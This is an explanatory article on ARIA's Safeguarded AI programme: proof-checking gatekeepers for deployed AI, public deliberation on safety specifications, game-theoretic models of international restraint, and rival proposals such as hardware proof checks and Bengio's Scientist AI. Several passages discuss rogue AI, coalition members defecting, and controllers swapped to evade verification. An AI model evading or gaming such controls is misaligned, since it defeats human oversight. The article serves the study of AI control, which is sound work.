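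Discussion would not settle every disagreement, so he also wanted mathematical methods for reaching a compromise. Suppose a city and a group of islands share a scarce vaccine. Compared with having no agreement, plan A is worth 9 points to the city and 1 to the islands, while plan B is worth 5 and 4. Adding the points favours plan A, by 10 to 9. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard method in economics, multiplies them and favours plan B, by 20 to 9. Choosing a formula is a political decision, and the programme did not commit to one.

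The role of affected groups shrank as the plan developed. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple moved the gate from the machine learning area to tooling and renamed it "sociotechnical integration", but kept the decision on each deployment. By April 2025, the plan was for the non-profit to have its own process for those decisions and for the social scientists to look for weaknesses in it. Ammann kept the discussion of acceptable risk in the second thesis, but her plans for this area don't include a go/no-go decision.

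A vote on every deployment could probably have worked for four applications. It would be much harder with 100 domains that each released an update every month, which would mean 1,200 decisions a year. By comparison, the AI & Democracy Foundation, which leads one of the funded projects, says its team members have designed or led just over 30 intensive deliberative processes in total.

Affected groups could keep up by setting standing limits and leaving routine updates to the checker. In the 2024 call for this area, Dalrymple suggested adapting societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries use. Such a curve shows how often people will accept accidents of a given size. They might accept one accident every 100 years that kills at least one person, but only one every 10,000 years that kills at least 100. If a new version of a controller provably stayed below the curve, it would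 not need a fresh debate.

Standing limits are also hard to set because risks add up across domains. If the public accepts one accident with 100 or more deaths every 10,000 years from all gated AI, and 50 domains share that allowance equally, each domain can have only one such accident every 500,000 years. Adding a domain would mean either tighter limits for the others or a higher total risk. Groups that each discuss a single domain can't make that choice, so one body would have to consider all the domains together.

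Precedent could also save time. The AI & Democracy Foundation is exploring a "case law" approach, modelled on the courts, for connecting public deliberation to AI systems. If it worked for safety specifications, one carefully argued decision about cold vaccines could guide many similar ones. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. That would support reserving full deliberation for new kinds of risk.

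### What ARIA has funded so far

ARIA offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months, due to start in March 2025. ARIA chose six teams:

- The Institute for Law & AI is studying AI that follows the law.
- The Meaning Alignment Institute is building a research field around better formal models of society.
- The Centre for Future Generations is working on governance for organisations that develop advanced AI.
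- The University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German security research centre, are looking for ways to verify an AI's safety without exposing private information.
- Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's differing preferences about safety.
- The AI & Democracy Foundation is designing public deliberation that produces formal safety specifications.

ARIA's project pages describe the teams' aims but report no findings. The central question is whether ordinary people can produce a specification precise enough for a proof, and this is hard to test properly until a gatekeeper is ready for them to make decisions about.

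Dalrymple planned to spend a further £1 million on studying the effects of gated AI on society, with a call expected around late 2026. He also asked how to share the gains if gated AI automated many jobs, and suggested insurance for workers in particular industries or occupations.

### Tools that rivals could share

ARIA wanted the tools to be open so that organisations that distrust each other could check each other's AI. Dalrymple called them the "platform for a global assurance mechanism", through which countries and companies could confirm that everyone was following internationally agreed rules. He required permissive open-source licences for the software and a promise from developers not to use patents aggressively.

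Suppose two rival countries agree that AI may control their power stations only if it meets a certain specification. One sends the other its controller, world model and certificate. The second country runs the certificate through its own copy of the checker, whose code its experts have inspected. This lets it confirm that the proof is valid without trusting the first country's AI, engineers or computers. If a private company owned the checker, either side might lose access to it or suspect a hidden flaw.

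The first country might not want to reveal how its controller works. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it shows that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Dalrymple mentions this possibility in a footnote to the first thesis and says the computational overhead is substantial but falling. The Birmingham and CISPA project is in the same area.

The open licences did not cover most of the non-profit's machine learning work, which it would have kept secret, or the applications teams' models and controllers, which the teams would have owned. These limits could slow the spread of gatekeepers, because a second drug company might have to rebuild a model that the first had already paid for. They also make joined models harder to assemble and audit, since several owners would have to agree to share. Ammann still allows proprietary applications, on the grounds that commercial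 products can attract investment and bring verified systems into use.

She also points out that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use. A company could show inspectors a valid certificate for a cautious controller and then run a faster, unverified one. To detect the switch, inspectors would need evidence from the machine itself, such as a digital fingerprint of the network it is running. Ammann thinks existing work on confidential computing and software supply chains could help, but researchers still have to adapt it to systems of this size.

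## Why would rivals agree to run superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers?

Shared tools would let rivals check each other's AI, but the rivals would still need a reason to hold back. A country that kept its superhuman AI behind gatekeepers could fall far behind a rival that did not. Dalrymple thought rivals could still come to see restraint as in their own interest. The first thesis relied on an agreement between rivals to spread gatekeepers from a few industries to all of them, but Ammann later judged a timely agreement less likely.

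Dalrymple called this the programme's "most aspirational theory of change". It begins with a worldwide scientific consensus on four claims:

- Researchers have a feasible way to develop frontier AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- These systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.
- The defences could be ready in less than 15 years, after which it would be safe to release superhuman AI fully.
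- In the meantime, gated AI could earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would.

He argued that if the leading players believed all four, they could agree to the restriction and none would gain by breaking it. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best response to everyone else's.

The restriction would cover all superhuman AI in every industry, so a company couldn't put its grid controller behind a gatekeeper and then sell an unrestricted superhuman chatbot. But the agreement would require gatekeepers only until the defences were ready. After that, the share of AI use behind gatekeepers could fall to any level.

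Dalrymple gave an example of such a defence in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A superhuman AI could run a factory that builds other factories, which would make protective masks for a pandemic. Verifiers would only have to show that the robots make masks and not other things, such as drones, so they would not have to understand every virus.

*Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a supporter's post that welcomed the first thesis, says a key motive is to shift incentives away from a "race to the bottom". Dalrymple used a small mathematical model to try to show how that could happen.

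### The two-player game

The model, in an appendix to the first thesis, has two players who each choose once between a safe and a mainstream design. A safe player uses superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until the defences are ready, while a mainstream player uses it without restriction from the start. Winning the race with unrestricted AI is worth 1 if the AI causes no accident. If either player causes an accident, the outcome is worth 0 to both.

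| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident with a safe design | 0.6% |
| Chance of an accident with a mainstream design | 50% |
| Chance that a safe player beats a mainstream one | 5% |
| Chance of winning when both choose the same design | 50% |
| What the loser keeps if mainstream AI wins | 10% of the winner's value |
| What the loser keeps if safe AI wins | At least 99% of the winner's value |
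| Annual discount rate | 5.33% |
| Length of the restriction (T) | 10 years |
| Value of gated AI during the restriction (α₀) | 16.9% of unrestricted AI's value |

The discount rate measures impatience. At 5.33 per cent, the main American interest rate at the time, £1 next year is worth about 95p today. The symbol γ stands for this yearly factor, 1/1.0533.

Dalrymple then works out α, the fraction of unrestricted AI's total value that a safe player keeps:

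α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

The term γᵀ is the share of all future value that arrives after the restriction ends. For ten years it is 0.595, so the restricted decade accounts for only 0.405 of the total. Gated AI earns 16.9 per cent of that part, and unrestricted AI earns everything afterwards:

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.663

The four possible payoffs to player A follow from this.

| A's choice | B's choice | Calculation | A's payoff |
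|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.663 × 0.995 × 0.994 | 0.66 |
| Safe | Mainstream | 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | Safe | 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 | 0.51 |
| Mainstream | Mainstream | 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) | 0.28 |

When both are safe, the winner gets its full share and the loser gets 99 per cent, which gives an average of 0.995, and the chance of avoiding an accident is 0.994. If only A is safe, it has a 5 per cent chance of winning with its gated AI. If B wins instead, there is a 50 per cent chance of an accident, and A keeps a tenth of the value if there isn't one.

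If only A is mainstream, it nearly always wins, but half of those wins end in an accident. In the rare cases when B wins, A gets almost as much as B because safe players share. If both are mainstream, A has an even chance of winning and both face the same 50 per cent risk of an accident.

### Two stable outcomes

If B is safe, A gets 0.66 by being safe and 0.51 by being mainstream. If B is mainstream, A gets 0.28 by being mainstream and 0.08 by being safe. Each player does better by copying the other, so "both safe" and "both mainstream" are Nash equilibria.

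Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone goes hungry. Both would rather share the stag, but each will hunt a hare if he doubts the other will help.

The payoffs show how much confidence A needs. If q is the probability that B will be safe, A should be safe when:

0.66q + 0.08(1 − q) > 0.51q + 0.28(1 − q)

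This is true when q is above about 57 per cent. At 60 per cent confidence, A expects 0.43 from the safe design and 0.41 from the mainstream one. At 50 per cent, it expects 0.37 from the safe design and 0.39 from the mainstream one, so it races.

Better technology can lower this threshold but can't remove it. Even if using gatekeepers meant giving up nothing (α = 1), A would still need to be about 28 per cent sure that B would cooperate. The scientific consensus would therefore make an agreement possible but wouldn't be enough to bring it about.

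Promises would not add much confidence either, because even a player who secretly intends to race has an incentive to promise restraint. That player gets 0.51 if the other holds back and only 0.28 if both race.

The revised thesis included some practical steps to build trust, such as joint workshops, long research visits, working groups and arrangements for sharing safety information. Dalrymple was particularly interested in countries whose researchers are exempt from a British security check on foreigners who study sensitive subjects. American researchers are exempt but Chinese researchers are not, so these contacts would have done the least to build trust with China, which was probably the most important relationship.

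### How long could the restriction last?

A longer restriction delays more of the value and makes breaking the agreement more attractive. Joint restraint stops being an equilibrium when its payoff falls to what a player could get by breaking it:

0.989α = 0.475 + 0.049α

The solution is α = 0.505. So the agreement holds only while the safe path keeps slightly more than half of unrestricted AI's value. Putting that figure back into the formula for α gives the longest restriction for each level of interim value:

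| Value of gated AI during the restriction | Longest restriction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.1 years |
| 5% of unrestricted AI's value | 14.2 years |
| 16.9% | 17.4 years |
| 51% or more | No limit |

Players would accept 13 years with no income from superhuman AI, because more than half of the value would still be available to them afterwards. Raising the interim value from nothing to 5 per cent extends this period by only about one year.

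The 5 per cent figure is what gated AI earns as a share of what unrestricted AI would have earned, so it is not a forecast of how much of the economy gatekeepers would govern. If unrestricted AI would add £1 trillion a year to an economy, 5 per cent is £50 billion, whether that comes from one industry or many.

The thesis's two limits also narrowly fail to make joint restraint the better choice when both are at their worst. With a 15-year restriction and an interim value of 5 per cent, restraint is worth 0.48 and breaking the agreement is worth 0.50. For the two to be equal, a 15-year restriction needs an interim value of nearly 9 per cent.

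Dalrymple expected the programme to change the game mainly by changing people's beliefs about these two numbers. A chart in the thesis marks three points, which the revised version describes in words. The last two columns below come from putting those points into the model.

| Point on the chart | Years | Interim value | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | Deadlock | No level is enough |
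| What they would believe after the programme succeeded | 13 | 6% | Stag Hunt | 87% |
| What would then actually be true | 10 | 16.9% | Stag Hunt | 57% |

In a Deadlock, both players prefer a race to joint restraint. With a 30-year wait, joint restraint is worth 0.23 and racing 0.28, so neither player has a reason to agree to restraint. The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between Deadlock and the Stag Hunt. Both players would be better off holding back together, but each gains by racing whatever the other does. For example, under a 20-year restriction with 5 per cent interim value, joint restraint is worth 0.38, but a player who breaks it can expect 0.49.

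The middle row of the table is less encouraging than its label suggests. Players who believed its figures of 13 years and 6 per cent would only just be in a Stag Hunt, and would have to be 87 per cent sure of each other's cooperation. Moderate trust would be enough only if a successful demonstration persuaded people of something close to the more favourable "reality".

Impatience matters even more than interim value. With no interim value, a player who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year would accept a restriction of about seven years, while one who discounts at 1 per cent would accept about 69. The formula also assumes that unrestricted AI is worth the same amount every year. If its value grew over time, more of the total would come after the restriction ended, and players would lose less by waiting.

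Players in the model choose only once. In practice they could leave the agreement at any time, but the temptation to leave might weaken as the end came nearer. If the accident risk from mainstream AI was still 50 per cent with two years left, staying would have a payoff of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for breaking the agreement. Staying would be better unless that risk had fallen below about 9 per cent.

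### How likely is an accident?

The model's result depends mostly on its 50 per cent accident risk, which Dalrymple chose as the "minimally confident" figure rather than estimating it from evidence. If the true answer is either 0 or 100 per cent and nobody knows which, a guess of 50 per cent can be wrong by at most 50 points, while a guess of 10 per cent could be wrong by 90. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but a government with its own view of the risk has no reason to adopt the figure.

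The next table keeps the other assumptions, including the ten-year restriction in the two middle columns and the 16.9 per cent interim value throughout.

| Accident risk from mainstream AI | Game | Confidence needed | Longest restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough | 11 months |
| 20% | Prisoner's Dilemma | No level is enough | 5 years |
| 40% | Stag Hunt | 82% | 12 years |
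| 50% | Stag Hunt | 57% | 17 years |
| 70% | Stag Hunt | 23% | 35 years |
| 95% | No Conflict | None | No limit |

The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt at a risk of about 34 per cent. Above about 93 per cent, a player would choose the safe design even if the other raced, which Dalrymple calls No Conflict. His own chart of these changes uses a discount rate of 1 per cent, so players lose much less by waiting and the first threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

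Both players also have to believe in the danger. If A puts the risk at 50 per cent and B at 10 per cent, B will race, and A's best response is to race as well.

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk was 50 per cent or more, but that they did not. His own estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe had fallen below 5 per cent. That estimate includes misuse and war as well as accidents, so it is only a rough substitute for the accident risk in his model, but using it there turns his Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. He added that some players would now prefer racing to everyone slowing down, which makes the game a Deadlock. In his model, a 5 per cent risk produces a Deadlock if the restriction lasts longer than about 16 years.

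The repeated game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar transition. Two cautious players earn 59 for every 68 that two reckless players would earn if there were no risk of disaster, so joint caution becomes better than joint recklessness only when the risk passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 per cent. Even then, each player gains by being reckless in any given round, so a mutual interest in caution isn't enough to make the players cautious.

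### How bad is an accident compared with losing?

A philosophy teacher's online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that cooperation is possible at much lower risks. In its model, the boundary between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt is:

gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from disaster)

The boundary depends on how bad disaster is relative to how good winning is, with both measured against the outcome in which everybody pauses. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 50 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the boundary is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the boundary is 1 per cent.

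With Dalrymple's numbers, this formula gives 34 per cent, almost the same answer as his own model. Joint restraint is worth 0.66, and compared with that, winning with unrestricted AI gains 0.34 and an accident loses 0.66. The two models therefore differ mainly in how bad a disaster would be. Dalrymple's numbers make it only about twice as bad as winning is good, which seems low if the accident is human extinction. A government that thought it nine times as bad as winning is good could rationally join an agreement at a risk of 10 per cent.

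But leaders may see the gain from winning as large. A reader of the essay pointed out that superhuman AI could greatly extend the life of an ageing leader who would otherwise die. The same reader suggested, though, that losing to a rival with many of the same values might not be so bad, which would make racing less urgent.

Dalrymple also assumes that any accident leaves both players with nothing. If an accident instead left each with a third of the value of winning, breaking the agreement would have a payoff of about 0.67, slightly more than joint restraint, and the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who think they could recover from an accident therefore have less reason to hold back.

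Agreement is easier if more than one AI can cause a disaster, whereas both models assume that only the winner's can. If two mainstream systems each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing one, the risk from a race is 75 per cent, the payoff from racing halves to 0.14, and a player needs to be only 28 per cent confident that the other will show restraint.

The release of unrestricted AI at the end of the agreement is another weak point. The model assumes a 0.6 per cent chance of an accident on the entire safe path, including everything after the release. If the defences were poor and release carried a separate risk of losing all later value, players in the model would still keep to a ten-year agreement until that risk reached about 27 per cent. They might therefore tolerate bad defences, even though the agreement was meant to give people time to build good ones.

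### Sharing the gains

Under the agreement, players would have little reason to race each other with gated AI, because the loser would still get at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. Dalrymple assumes the gap would be this small because he thinks a safe design would be "multilateralist", serving many countries.

If the loser kept only 10 per cent of the winner's value, as in a mainstream race, joint restraint would be worth 0.36 on average and breaking the agreement 0.48. The players would be back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The loser has to keep about half of the winner's value for restraint to remain an equilibrium, which is much less than 99 per cent. The gatekeeper doesn't enforce any sharing, so countries would need a separate arrangement, such as shared ownership or guaranteed access to gated systems.

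### More than two players

The United States and China are the obvious rivals, but several companies within each country could also break an agreement. Suppose there are ten players, the payoffs stay the same, and one defector is enough to start a race. Each player must then be 57 per cent sure that all nine others will hold back. If the others' choices are independent, that means being about 94 per cent sure of each one.

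Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, is more hopeful. He told Tom Reed in an interview that agreement among fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow AI down, including company heads, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. A group that small can negotiate directly, and its members can make their commitments conditional on each other's. Their choices would then no longer be independent, so the calculation above is too pessimistic.

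In a related argument about two countries, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma as a description of the AI race, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Dalrymple's players choose at the same time and can't influence each other. Suppose instead that B has a 50 per cent chance of holding back if A does, but only a 20 per cent chance if A visibly races. A can then expect 0.37 from restraint and 0.32 from racing, so restraint is the better choice even though A's confidence that B will hold back is below 57 per cent.

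### Cheating in secret

This reasoning works only if each side can see what the other is doing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two writers who think an agreement would fail because the sides would lack this visibility. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy, since a lead of a few months could become permanent. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve and fire back if attacked, but a country that has stopped building AI can't respond in time when a rival's secret project succeeds.

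The essay partly answers this. In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure that the other will comply, so the game doesn't become a Prisoner's Dilemma just because being cheated would do great harm. But the greater the harm, the more certainty each side will demand, and the essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

A gatekeeper's certificate can show that a declared AI system meets its specification, but not that a country has no undeclared systems. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that a country could hide data centres under a mountain without leaving the traces in the air or ground that reveal a nuclear test. An agreement covering all superhuman AI would therefore need both software to check proofs and inspectors to find hidden computers.

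*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this problem in a more detailed model. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Other company heads, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, soon expressed support.

In the model, two firms can set their speed of development at any time, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms can either race or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research.

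The firms' choices depend on the effective risk of racing, the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed (g), the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits (a), and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them (b).

| Effective risk | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing, but not constant racing |

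In one of their examples, safety research moves at half of full speed, a is 2 and b is 1, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective risk of 0.9 falls between them, so either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races immediately, so holding back alone leaves it worse off, as in Dalrymple's Stag Hunt.

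Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and an effective risk of 0.9 would rule out constant racing. This supports the idea that a research programme could change the game without first changing anyone's values. But when the danger grows in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety research, a race can still continue at a low enough risk, however close safety research comes to full speed.

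Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between developing a model in private and releasing it. A firm can use the delay to build a secret lead before its rival can respond. Pacing fails regardless of the delay when the effective risk is low, and can survive any delay when the risk is high enough. Between those levels, if the maximum danger is also low enough, pacing survives only when the delay is short. A firm that would keep the agreement if inspections were prompt may therefore break it if its rival would take too long to find out.

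## How far do other advocates want gatekeeping to reach?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a rule that powerful computer chips must be unable to run AI without a valid proof. Such chips would make it much harder for a country to cheat on an agreement in secret. Their plan goes further than the agreement in ARIA's first thesis. Other advocates of proof-based safety ask for less, and by 2026 Dalrymple did too.

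### Proof checks built into hardware

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, propose that every program for a powerful chip come with a proof that it meets a specification. The chip would run the program only after checking the proof. Secure hardware would control dangerous machines in the same way, so that a drone could take off, or a DNA synthesiser start work, only if the action met a formal rule. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its cryptographic keys.

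Society would agree on the rules and on how to change them, for example by a specified vote. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to American drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine, but for AI the hardware would enforce the rules.

They illustrate the plan's reach with the example of a terrorist group that wants to release a deadly virus. The group needs an AI to design the virus, a data centre to run the AI, a laboratory to make the DNA and drones to spread the virus. Each of these would require its own proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat several independent checks.

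Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the technology first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They also see benefits in using it "throughout society", and they set no end date. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to comply. Chips sold before the rule took effect could still run any program, so governments would have to collect them or wait for them to become obsolete.

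The case for such a wide rule rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement true in all models of a theory. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a safety property without a proof must have a way to fail, which a powerful and malicious AI could find. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, while the chip requires one that somebody has found. A compulsory check would therefore also block safe programs whose proofs were too hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro accept a high price for safety, asking whether survival is worth $1 trillion, or even $50 trillion, of the world's yearly output, which they put at $105 trillion.

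### One AI to protect everyone

Dalrymple's own first plan covered far fewer systems. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad in December 2022, proposed a single "stop-gap" AI that would end the period when somebody might build a catastrophic one. Researchers could then take their time over harder questions about what values AI should have.

A coalition would build a world model that its human members understood, and train a top-level AI to plan within it. This AI would assign tasks to narrow, short-lived AIs. Software would calculate how much each group of stakeholders would gain from each possible plan and pick a compromise. The stakeholders would then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. Everything the top-level AI did would be backed by a proof, but the proof would cover only that AI and its helpers.

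The specification would also be modest. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, compares it to protecting people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which doesn't require understanding music. Dalrymple wanted to define safety by boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. The AI could then protect people from violence and pandemics, which cross that boundary, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside it.

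The sources differ on how long the AI would run. Dalrymple suggested that the coalition might let it run for some decades. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level AI and a minute for its helpers, with rewards that turn negative if an AI runs past its limit. They report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding a specification that would be safe for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

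Joining the coalition would be voluntary. In Dalrymple's roadmap, AI companies would commit money in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would be in place by 2029. Kolly and Segerie thought the main companies would also have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. People outside the coalition would have no such choice, because the AI might build infrastructure on a planetary scale. Kolly and Segerie asked who would represent them, and how much weight countries, religions, companies and future generations should each have.

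In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note that the first thesis had largely replaced this draft. His plan had changed from building one AI that would act for the whole world to developing a method for making many narrow AIs, which is why the later plan needed a rule for everyone else's AI.

### A duty that grows with the risk

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote with 16 others, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann, takes a more conventional regulatory approach. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their AI is safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

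They don't set a fixed threshold, but they say strong guarantees become increasingly important from the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act on their own to a limited degree. Weaker systems could presumably continue with testing alone.

The paper also grades how strong a guarantee is, with a separate scale for each component.

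| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | Experts have audited the whole model | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read |

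One system can combine several levels. A self-driving car might have a nearly perfect model of its sensors and a much rougher one of pedestrians. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much they have left unchecked. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts level 6, where the method only approaches the right answer as computing power grows. A law based on that definition would therefore allow some systems whose guarantees they would not call strong.

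Their eight examples go well beyond grids and supply chains. Some are close to existing practice, such as translating software between programming languages. Others include household robots, medical diagnosis, screening DNA orders, and an AI that designs ways to stabilise the climate. The climate example would need a model of how the climate responds to deliberate intervention.

A guarantee could also expire. Operators might deploy an AI for a fixed time, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but it adds less protection against a faulty world model than it may seem to. The grid battery's day-long guarantee fell to about 92 per cent because of possible model error. A one-hour guarantee would be 99.6 per cent, but over 24 hourly renewals it would fall to the same 92 per cent unless engineers used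 the renewals to correct the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a compulsory standard for dangerous systems. They acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless it is implemented globally, but they leave it to other writers to work out how to get every country to adopt the standard.

### An AI that checks other AIs

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and another co-author of that paper, wants to use an AI that predicts but doesn't act. People could use it to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

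Ordinary machine learning is poorly suited to this because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, it is often confidently wrong in new situations. Bengio's method instead keeps many theories of how the world works and gives each a probability based on the evidence. Suppose an AI agent wants to change the settings at a chemical plant. A theory with a 90 per cent probability puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, while a rival theory with a 10 per cent probability puts it at one in a hundred. The overall risk is:

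0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the screen blocks the action. A system that kept only the likeliest theory would have allowed it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call their version Scientist AI. It would help human researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents that companies build despite the dangers. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

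Such a screen could cover more kinds of activity than Dalrymple's gatekeepers, since the AI learns its theories from data and engineers don't have to write a new model for each industry. But its guarantee is weaker, because the screen produces an estimate, and an undertrained neural network may estimate badly. The screen would work for as long as an agent was running, but only if the agent's operator had installed it. Covering every agent would still require a law or an agreement.

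### Growth by voluntary use

*Gaia Network*, a proposal from December 2023, begins with small local models. Its supporters agreed with most of Dalrymple's 2022 plan but wanted to reach its goal more gradually. Organisations would share their models on an open network and build on each other's. A network that starts with farming might attract greenhouse owners, who also need models of energy use. Factories could then use the energy models and add their own.

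As the network proved accurate, its supporters would encourage people and AI systems to rely on it for more decisions. They tested the first steps in a pilot but had not fully built the rest. A follow-up post, also called *Gaia Network*, describes the planned defences against collusion as "a research bet". According to the post, ordinary laws and institutions would govern the network for a very long time, if not forever.

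The network is closer to a shared reference library than to a gatekeeper. Better information may help users make safer decisions, but a reckless company can ignore the network. So it could spread widely through the economy and still leave the most dangerous AI unchecked.

### Dalrymple changes his mind

All these plans assume that powerful AI may be untrustworthy, but by 2026 Dalrymple doubted that assumption. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

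In the published dialogue *Is there a natural abstraction of good* (Alfour), davidad explained part of his reasoning. He still thinks an AI could in principle be very capable without being good. But he believes the most efficient way to make AI capable in practice involves teaching it nearly every human concept, including moral ones, and that this makes alignment "much much easier" than he had expected. In another dialogue that month, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad), he said that AI development, including AI improving itself, would probably lead to systems that could end the dangerous period in a broadly acceptable way, as he had intended his 2022 design for a stop-gap AI to do. He still called the remaining risk unacceptable.

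Dalrymple went further a few months later on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that in all his work from 2022 to 2025, he had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent one. He still thought the method was technically possible, but no longer expected governments and companies to agree to use it. He now expects both rogue AI and a large number of well-behaved AIs, which could form a coalition to defend against it.

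In this plan, proofs help AIs trust each other's work. Coalition members might spend most of their time on ordinary business software, which would give their owners a reason to pay for them, and the rest on public goods such as verified operating systems for phones. A proof would cover the finished software, and the AI that wrote it could remain free to do other things.

Dalrymple relies on the coalition's size to protect it from its own members. If 20 AIs work together and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of turning against the others on a given day, the chance that a majority will do so on the same day is less than one in a trillion trillion. If all 20 share the same flaw, that chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000, so he wants members with different instructions and from different developers. He has no firm account of how the coalition would start, which he called "a bit of a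 gap in my strategy".

He still favours one compulsory measure, an agreement between the United States and China to stop releasing their most capable models for anyone to download and offer them only through services with filters against catastrophic misuse. These filters would be classifiers, which are trained to recognise dangerous requests and come with no proof.

If the world chose caution, Dalrymple would still want the sealed box that releases only provably unique solutions. He guessed that problems with such solutions account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, so his strictest version of gatekeeping would leave out most of the economy.

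His optimism is hard for others to check because it draws not only on some published research but also on years of private conversations with new models about how wise they seem. He admitted, "I can't even transfer the evidence". According to Transformer's article, some of the largest problems in alignment are far from solved. If that is right, a coalition of supposedly well-behaved AIs would be a much weaker safeguard than the gatekeepers it replaces.

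### From voluntary use to a universal rule

The table starts with the least demanding proposal. Some placements involve judgement, since several of the proposals say little about enforcement.

| Proposal | What it checks | Who does the checking | For how long | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia Network | Decisions that users choose to base on shared models | Users | No end date | No |
| Dalrymple's 2026 view | Software that AIs make for each other and the public | AIs in the coalition | No end date | No, apart from misuse filters on the strongest models |
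| Bengio's Scientist AI | Actions of AI agents | The agents' operators | While the agents run | Only if a law requires it |
| Open Agency Architecture | One protective AI and its helpers | An international coalition | Weeks to decades | For members |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | AI above a risk threshold | Developers, with regulators able to challenge them | Fixed periods or indefinitely | Yes, above the threshold |
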